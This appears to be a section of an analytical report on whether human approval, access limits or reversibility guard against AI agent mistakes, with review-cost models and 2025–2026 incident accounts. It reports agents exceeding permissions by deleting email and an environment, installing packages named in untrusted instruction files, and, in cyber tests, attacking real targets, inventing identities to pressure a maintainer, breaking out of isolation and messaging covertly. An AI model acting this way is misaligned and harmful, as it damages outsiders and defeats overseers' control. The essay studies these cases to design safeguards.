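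The October 2026 attack on ConnectWise is the best recent test of the speed argument. ConnectWise sells software for managing other companies' IT, and the intruders reached customers' systems through its Cloud Backup service. Greig (2026) reported Microsoft's findings for The Record in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*. Microsoft attributed the attack to a group aligned with the Chinese government that used AI agents, and found that in several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. At one point it made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. Greig writes that such a pace leaves human defenders no time to detect and respond.

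It would be impossible for people to approve 2,900 responses a minute, but it is also unnecessary. According to Microsoft, account lockouts made up nearly 98% of all the activity, and most of the group's targeting failed. A lockout follows a fixed rule, a mistaken one inconveniences a single user, and an administrator can undo it. This supports automatic action where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. It is weaker support for giving an AI agent discretion, because lockouts don't require any judgment.

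The attackers also had a person in charge. *AI, Scripts, Operator*, by the security company Huntress, compares the company's own records with Microsoft's account and concludes that they are consistent with scripted tools steered by an operator. Evidently a person can direct an operation without approving each step, as Aubley would have defenders do.

An approver who took ten minutes, or even an hour, would have made little difference to the defenders' timeline, which ran to days. Microsoft counted more than 111,000 failed sign-ins on 11 October alone, a number that would take less than 40 minutes to reach at the peak rate. McCallion (2026), in *ConnectWise breach*, dates the detection to 16 October, five days later. ConnectWise published a security notice on 17 October and suspended Cloud Backup. Kovar (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO*, reported that the service came back on 28 October.

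Suspending the service, which cut customers off from their backups for about 11 days, is also a good example of a step that a person should have to approve. ConnectWise's chief technology officer, David Raissipour, described it to Kovar as throwing "the big kill switch". The decision may well have been right, since the company said it saw no successful activity in its own systems while its partners could still have been at risk. But an AI agent that suspended the service over a false alarm would have caused a serious outage.

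### When approval becomes a formality

Security teams already had more to review than they could manage before AI agents added to it. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a paper for the SANS Institute, reports that large organisations receive 3,000 or more alerts a day and that two-thirds of teams cannot keep up. Prophet Security's 2025 survey found an average of 960 a day across organisations of all sizes. At six minutes each, 960 alerts would take 96 hours, a full day's work for 12 people.

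Counts like these depend heavily on what reaches the analyst. In two weeks of data from its customers, Sophos reduced 11.8 trillion events to 81,573 serious alerts, fewer than 50 for each organisation. A team that sees four serious alerts a day can study them all. So a company could check how much of the load comes from badly tuned detection rules before concluding that people can't keep up.

Teams that fall behind leave alerts unread. *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports on Prophet Security's 2026 survey of 250 security professionals, whose teams ignored 28% of alerts on average. In the same survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody had investigated later became a serious incident. Like Illumio's 35%, the 60% is the share of respondents who could recall at least one case, so it doesn't mean that most ignored alerts are dangerous.

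AI tools now set off security alerts. The security company Intezer reported a 685% rise in AI-related alerts between February and June 2026, a figure that has been widely repeated. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, classed 94.1% of these alerts as noise, meaning legitimate activity that triggered a rule written before AI agents existed. For example, a developer's coding agent may run commands that look like an intruder's. Another 5.8% were real risks, and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts out of 73,000, were real attacks. None of the alerts was a recommendation by an AI tool, so the 94.1% does not measure how often AI gives bad advice.

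A 685% rise means that AI-related alerts grew nearly eightfold from February to June. A reviewer with fixed hours who could spend six minutes on each of these alerts in February would have had 46 seconds for each by June. The rise is a useful warning about growth, but probably no team felt it that sharply, because AI-related alerts were still only 0.43% of the 16.9 million alerts that Intezer examined.

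Intezer's automated system closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts without an analyst seeing them, passed 5.4% to a person, and flagged the rest for follow-up. Real risks and attacks made up slightly more than 5.8% of the alerts, so at least about 300 of them did not go straight to a person, even if every alert the system passed on was real. Intezer sells this kind of automation, and by its own figures, automation also misses real problems or leaves them for later.

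False alarms change how people read alerts. Anyone who dismissed all of these alerts unread would have been right 94% of the time. The same applies to approval requests, and more strongly if bad requests are rarer than real risks were among the alerts. If 1% of an AI tool's recommendations are risky, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time and never delays anyone's work.

Careful reviewers get discouraging feedback. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations are risky, a reviewer who catches 70% of the risky ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones will reject 7 risky recommendations and about 50 sound ones, so about seven out of eight rejections will be mistakes. Engineers will complain about those 50 the same day, while the three risky ones that were approved may not come to light for months, if ever. This feedback will very likely lead the reviewer to approve more.

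Some users turn off approval requests. Fishbein says the main risk in the 5.8% is agents running with an option that stops them from asking permission. In every sample Intezer examined, a developer was using the option for legitimate work, presumably because the constant requests had become a nuisance. If users can turn approval off, they will do so when they lose patience, which is an argument for requesting it less often.

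### Reviewing everything or reviewing the worst

The share of risky recommendations that human approval stops depends on how much time a company devotes to review. Suppose an AI tool makes 1,000 recommendations a month, 10 of them risky, and reviewers catch 70% of the risky ones they read. At six minutes each, reviewing all 1,000 takes 100 hours and lets 3 risky ones through on average. Reviewing only the 100 most consequential takes 10 hours. If those 100 include 8 of the risky ones, reviewers miss an average of 2.4, and the 2 that nobody reads also go through, for a total of 4.4.

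| Review policy | Hours a month | Risky steps that get through |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 10 |
| 100 chosen at random | 10 | 9.3 |
| The 100 most consequential, 6 minutes each | 10 | 4.4 |
| The 100 most consequential, 30 minutes each, catching 90% | 50 | 2.8 |
| All 1,000, catching 70% | 100 | 3 |
| All 1,000 in a hurry, catching 50% | 100 | 5 |

The first 10 hours of well-aimed review stop 5.6 risky steps, or one for every 1.8 hours of work. The other 90 hours stop only 1.4 more, or one for every 64 hours. At £48 an hour, roughly the rate in the earlier laptop example, each of those later catches costs about £3,100 in reviewers' time. That is worth paying to avoid exposing a customer database, but not to keep one laptop online for an afternoon. The later catches come from the 900 less consequential steps, so they are more likely to prevent the smaller kind of harm, if the steps were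 ranked correctly.

Full review is also the policy most likely to lower the reviewers' catch rate, because they have to read ten times as much. If the rate falls below 56%, reviewing everything lets through more risky steps than reviewing the top 100 at 70%, and still takes ten times the hours. A company would do better to spend some of the saved time on the consequential steps. If spending half an hour on each raised the catch rate to 90%, those 50 hours would catch slightly more risky steps than 100 hours of full review at 70%. The 90% figure is invented, but it is plausible when the reviewer can phone whoever owns the system.

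Human review is effective in this example mainly because of the ranking. A random 100 steps would contain one risky step on average, so reviewing them would barely help. To get 8 of the 10 risky steps into the top 100, somebody has to know in advance which steps could do serious damage, and the earlier cases of the payment account and the refrigerated warehouse show how easily a dangerous step can look minor.

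Companies rarely know most of these inputs. If they keep records, they can count recommendations and time the reviews, but they don't know how many recommendations are risky or what share of the risky ones the ranking shows a reviewer. The 70% catch rate is lower than the West Point figures, which came from easy tasks, but it isn't a measurement.

A company can measure its own catch rate by planting recommendations it knows are bad and blocking them from taking effect. With about 80 planted cases, it could estimate a rate near 70% to within 10 percentage points. Sophos similarly advises security leaders in *AI Security 2026* to build tests from their real work, record how long analysts spend checking AI output, and find out whether analysts trust it too much or too little. The planted cases should resemble the tool's real mistakes and arrive at the usual pace, because reviewers who know they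 are being tested will read more carefully.

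## What happened when AI agents acted without approval

Reviewers can catch a bad step only if the agent waits for them. In Illumio's survey, 24% of respondents said AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action, but Lagonsin's account describes none of those actions. Published incidents give a better idea of what such actions look like and how people stop them. Some happened in ordinary work, but the most alarming happened in tests where researchers had asked AI agents to attack computers and had removed some of the usual safeguards.

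### The inbox at Meta

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta whose job is to get AI systems to do what people intend, set up an AI agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. She told it to "Confirm before acting" (Fortune, 2026), but it deleted more than 200 messages without asking, according to Çıtak (2026) in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*. Yue told it remotely to stop, but it carried on. She had to rush home and unplug it, according to Kayser-Bril (2026) in *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making.

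Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives Yue's explanation. When a long job exceeds the amount of text a language model can consider at once, the agent compresses the earlier text and continues from the shorter version. Her inbox was large, and the instruction to confirm was apparently lost in the compression. Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but wasn't sure whether she had missed one.

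Yue had asked for human approval, but only in an instruction the agent had to remember. If the email service had let the agent read and label messages but not delete them, losing that instruction would have done no harm. A separate program that held each deletion until Yue approved it would also have worked. So would a service that kept deleted messages for a month, provided the agent couldn't empty the bin.

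### Two failures at Amazon

Kayser-Bril's list of disasters also includes an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In mid-December 2025, a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending failed in part of mainland China. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* put the interruption at 13 hours, citing four people familiar with it. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the tool ran. Employees told the newspaper that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and that the engineers hadn't required the usual approval from a second person.

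Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It called the event extremely limited and said no customers had asked about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

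Amazon explained why the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. An engineer with the same excessive permissions could have deleted it too, but might well have tried a smaller repair first. Narrower permissions would have prevented the outage whoever was at fault. Requiring a second person's approval would probably have prevented it too, since a request to delete a live environment is hard to misread. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. Keeping the old environment until the new one worked would have shortened the outage, but wouldn't have stopped the agent from starting to replace it.

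In a later Amazon failure, the AI advised a person rather than acting on the system directly. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported in March that Amazon's shopping site had suffered four serious incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from the checkout for six hours. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice "that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". An internal document had named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer run of incidents, but Amazon removed the reference before the meeting for which the document was written.

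The wiki case resembles the bad recommendations behind Illumio's 35% figure, but it concerned keeping a site running, and someone is known to have followed the advice. The engineer could have rejected it. A second reviewer would have helped only if they knew the wiki was out of date or checked whether it was. If the agent had shown the page it relied on and the date of its last edit, the engineer might have noticed the problem alone.

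### Software that agents installed at large companies

In August 2026, researchers at an Israeli start-up showed that coding agents would follow instructions on a company's website to install software. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes the experiment. Many websites now publish instruction files for AI agents. The researchers found 8,265 of these files on 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology companies. On 120 sites, or about 2%, a file referred to software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered, so an attacker could have registered them.

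The researchers claimed a handful of the names and published harmless packages that reported back when a computer ran them. The first report came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more followed, and the researchers could see that coding agents had started the installations. The users had presumably asked the agents for help with programming and given them permission to run commands.

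Some of these agents may have had human approval. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Schneier (2026) quotes Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, as saying that agents don't question a vendor's documentation "and neither do the humans supervising them". A supervisor has little reason to refuse a request to install a package named in the vendor's own instructions, so requiring approval would probably have caught few of these cases.

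An access limit would have been more effective. A company can let its agents install software only from an internal collection that somebody has already checked, and a package published yesterday wouldn't be in it. Removing a package afterward would do little against real malware, which could already have sent passwords to a thief.

### Tests with some safeguards removed

AI companies and government institutes test how well agents can attack computers, usually by asking them to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. To measure the agents' full ability, testers often turn off the filters that block such attacks in commercial products. Three organisations disclosed in July and August 2026 that agents in these tests had gone after real targets.

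#### The UK's 19 unsanctioned actions

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 test runs of seven models. The institute deliberately gave the agents open internet access and disabled the developers' filters. It counted 19 actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

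In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, most of which were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

The institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped every run within an hour. They had general monitoring but weren't monitoring the test in real time. The institute also admits that it never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't finish without going beyond the task, but other agents went beyond it even when a proper solution was available.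 The programmer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the lack of filters.

Human approval worked in this case, but the approver was a stranger who had never agreed to supervise the institute's agent. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* recommends blocking agents' access to the internet, email and code repositories by default, and requiring human approval for code changes and outside communications. Either rule would probably have stopped the code before it reached the maintainer.

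#### Anthropic's six runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment.

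In four of the six runs, the model Opus 4.7 broke into the same organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Each time, it recognised that the system was real and continued. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package that 15 real systems ran, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. The package registry removed the package automatically after about an hour. A third model, used only for research, broke into one company's application and stopped by itself when it concluded that the target was real.

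The earliest of these incidents dates from April, but Anthropic found it only in late July. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both operational failures and faults in the models, including a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

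Anthropic had intended to limit access, and the limit would have prevented all three incidents if somebody had checked that the connection was closed. The company now says it relied mostly on that single layer. It has added a program that blocks an agent's attempts to leave its test environment and then alerts a person. This is much more practical than asking people to approve each action in 141,006 runs.

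#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents did more damage, even though their access was restricted. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working on hard security problems in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They got out through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, and looked for answers elsewhere. By 12 July 2026, they had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data. Later they gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

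An OpenAI alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced an intrusion without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI could have reacted sooner, since one of its teams had seen agents reaching the internet in late May. But the leaders who handled a related problem in early July didn't understand what that activity meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed warnings.

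Like the UK institute, OpenAI found that agents behaved worse when given impossible tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed with one another in messages they weren't supposed to be able to send. An office agent that has to restore a supplier's connection without knowing the supplier's new address faces a milder version of this situation, and letting it report that it can't finish is a simple precaution.

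The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that several agents might approve a step of moderate importance. One exchange shows why a second agent with the same goal is a poor substitute for a person. An agent working on Hugging Face reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused, but another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

#### The European Commission's response

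In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only asked for information and is assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the EU's AI Act. But the Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat these incidents as failures to assess risk.

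### Which safeguards would have helped

The table contains judgements based on the published accounts, because nobody has rerun these incidents with different safeguards. "Access limits" means effective limits, whether or not the organisation had tried to set any.

| Case | Human approval | Access limits | Easy reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted email at Meta | Yes, if enforced outside the agent | Yes | Yes |
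| Amazon's December outage | Probably | Yes | Would have shortened it |
| Amazon's outdated wiki | No, an engineer accepted the advice | Unlikely, since a person acted on it | Perhaps |
| Packages installed by coding agents | Rarely | Yes | No, if the packages had been malicious |
| UK tests | Yes, for contact with outsiders | Yes | Partly |
| Anthropic's tests | Only if limited to outside contact | Yes, but the intended limit was missing | No |
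| OpenAI's tests | Only if the agents couldn't get around it | Yes, but the agents broke through | No |

Access limits work best, which supports Nandakumara's view that they matter more than predicting what an agent will do. But they are software that people configure, and in these cases they failed about as often as they were tried. The engineer at Amazon had more access than anyone intended, Anthropic left a connection open by mistake, and OpenAI's agents found flaws in a barrier that its staff believed was closed. An agent blocked from the payroll database may still find a way in, because capable agents look harder for one than the software that access limits were designed for.

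Approval would have worked best for deletions and messages to outsiders, because these are few enough for a person to read and the person can see the danger in the request. It works worst when the request looks routine, as with the wiki advice and the packages. Undoing an agent's actions helps with deleted email and broken services but not with stolen data. Slankamenac's rule of giving agents more freedom over reversible steps therefore depends on people recognizing that access to confidential data is never fully reversible, even when the agent only reads it.

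The table omits monitoring because it limits harm only after a bad step, but it greatly affected how long the agents could continue. The UK institute took three days to notice, OpenAI took about a week from the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic took about three months in its earliest case. Yue noticed while her messages were disappearing, but she couldn't stop the agent without reaching the machine. An organisation that lets agents act alone needs a way to cut them off that doesn't rely on their cooperation.

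### Whether AI makes disasters more common

Kayser-Bril asks whether stories like Yue's amount to a trend, or whether people who trust a chatbot blindly would have done something foolish anyway. He concedes that even a long list of disasters could be cherry-picked, leaving out many cases in which AI helped. He still concludes that AI probably makes things worse.

His main argument is that people are likely to be more confident in a fix when it comes from a chatbot, because language models are good at changing people's beliefs and tend to flatter the user. Someone who copied the same fix from an internet forum a few years ago might have doubted it. He also asked three German computer repair shops whether they saw customers who had followed bad instructions from a chatbot. Two had seen none, but the third, in Munich, had seen several people make a damaged hard drive worse by running the tests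 and restarts a chatbot suggested.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, as Kayser-Bril partly admits. He calls it largely theoretical and found no study of how AI affects the security habits of people who don't program. Repair shops also see only the failures, because someone who rescues a hard drive with a chatbot's help has no reason to visit one. A 2023 study he cites found no significant difference between AI-written and human-written code in the number of critical mistakes, although the models it tested are now old.

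The published cases also suggest that these accidents don't happen only to careless people. Yue works on AI safety and had told the agent to ask first, and Amazon's engineers run one of the world's largest cloud services. (Kayser-Bril's description of Yue as Meta's head of AI security is slightly exaggerated.) But journalists are more likely to report an expert's embarrassing mistake than a student's, so the news coverage doesn't show who usually has these accidents.

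#### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

As with Illumio's 35%, calculating a failure rate would require the number of times people used AI, including the times nothing went wrong. Collections of incidents include only the failures somebody reported, and don't count those very precisely. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a monitor run by an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of messages, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page reports that it tried to. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), a summary written by AI, attributes at least two AWS outages to the tool, but Amazon told GeekWire that the second happened in a different part of the company.

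Closer investigation also turns up more cases. In September, Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* that investigators had found OpenAI's agents using ten more websites to exchange messages.

Two of the test disclosures include the number of runs, and they show how much the rate depends on test conditions. The UK institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is almost 2,000 times the second, although Mythos 5 took part in both tests. The institute gave every agent open internet access, which most of Anthropic's runs may not have had. It also counted attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, of which the UK tests might have had none.

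Even within the UK tests, the rate of misbehavior varied widely between models. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. These figures can't be applied to an office agent doing ordinary work with its filters on.

#### What would answer the question

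Even a proper rate for AI users wouldn't show whether AI or carelessness is to blame. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, 200 are careless and have a 5% chance of a computer disaster each year, while the other 800 have a 1% chance, and that using AI doesn't change either figure. If 80% of the careless people and 30% of the careful ones use AI, the disaster rate will be 2.6% among AI users and about 1.3% among everyone else, so AI would appear to double the risk.

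Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to the Financial Times. At that level of use, many outages will follow work done with AI, even if AI had nothing to do with them. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That claim would be much more convincing if Amazon published how many changes its engineers made with and without AI, and how many of each went wrong.

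The best test would have the same engineers do similar jobs with and without an agent, with the agent's jobs chosen at random. Otherwise the engineers might give it all the easy jobs, or all the ones they had already failed to fix. The test would have to be large because disasters are rare. If people working alone caused a serious failure in one change out of 10,000 and people with agents caused twice as many, researchers would need about 235,000 changes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need far fewer if they also counted near misses, such as deletions that the system refused or a reviewer rejected. If those occurred in 1% of changes without AI and 2% with it, about 2,300 changes of each kind would be enough.
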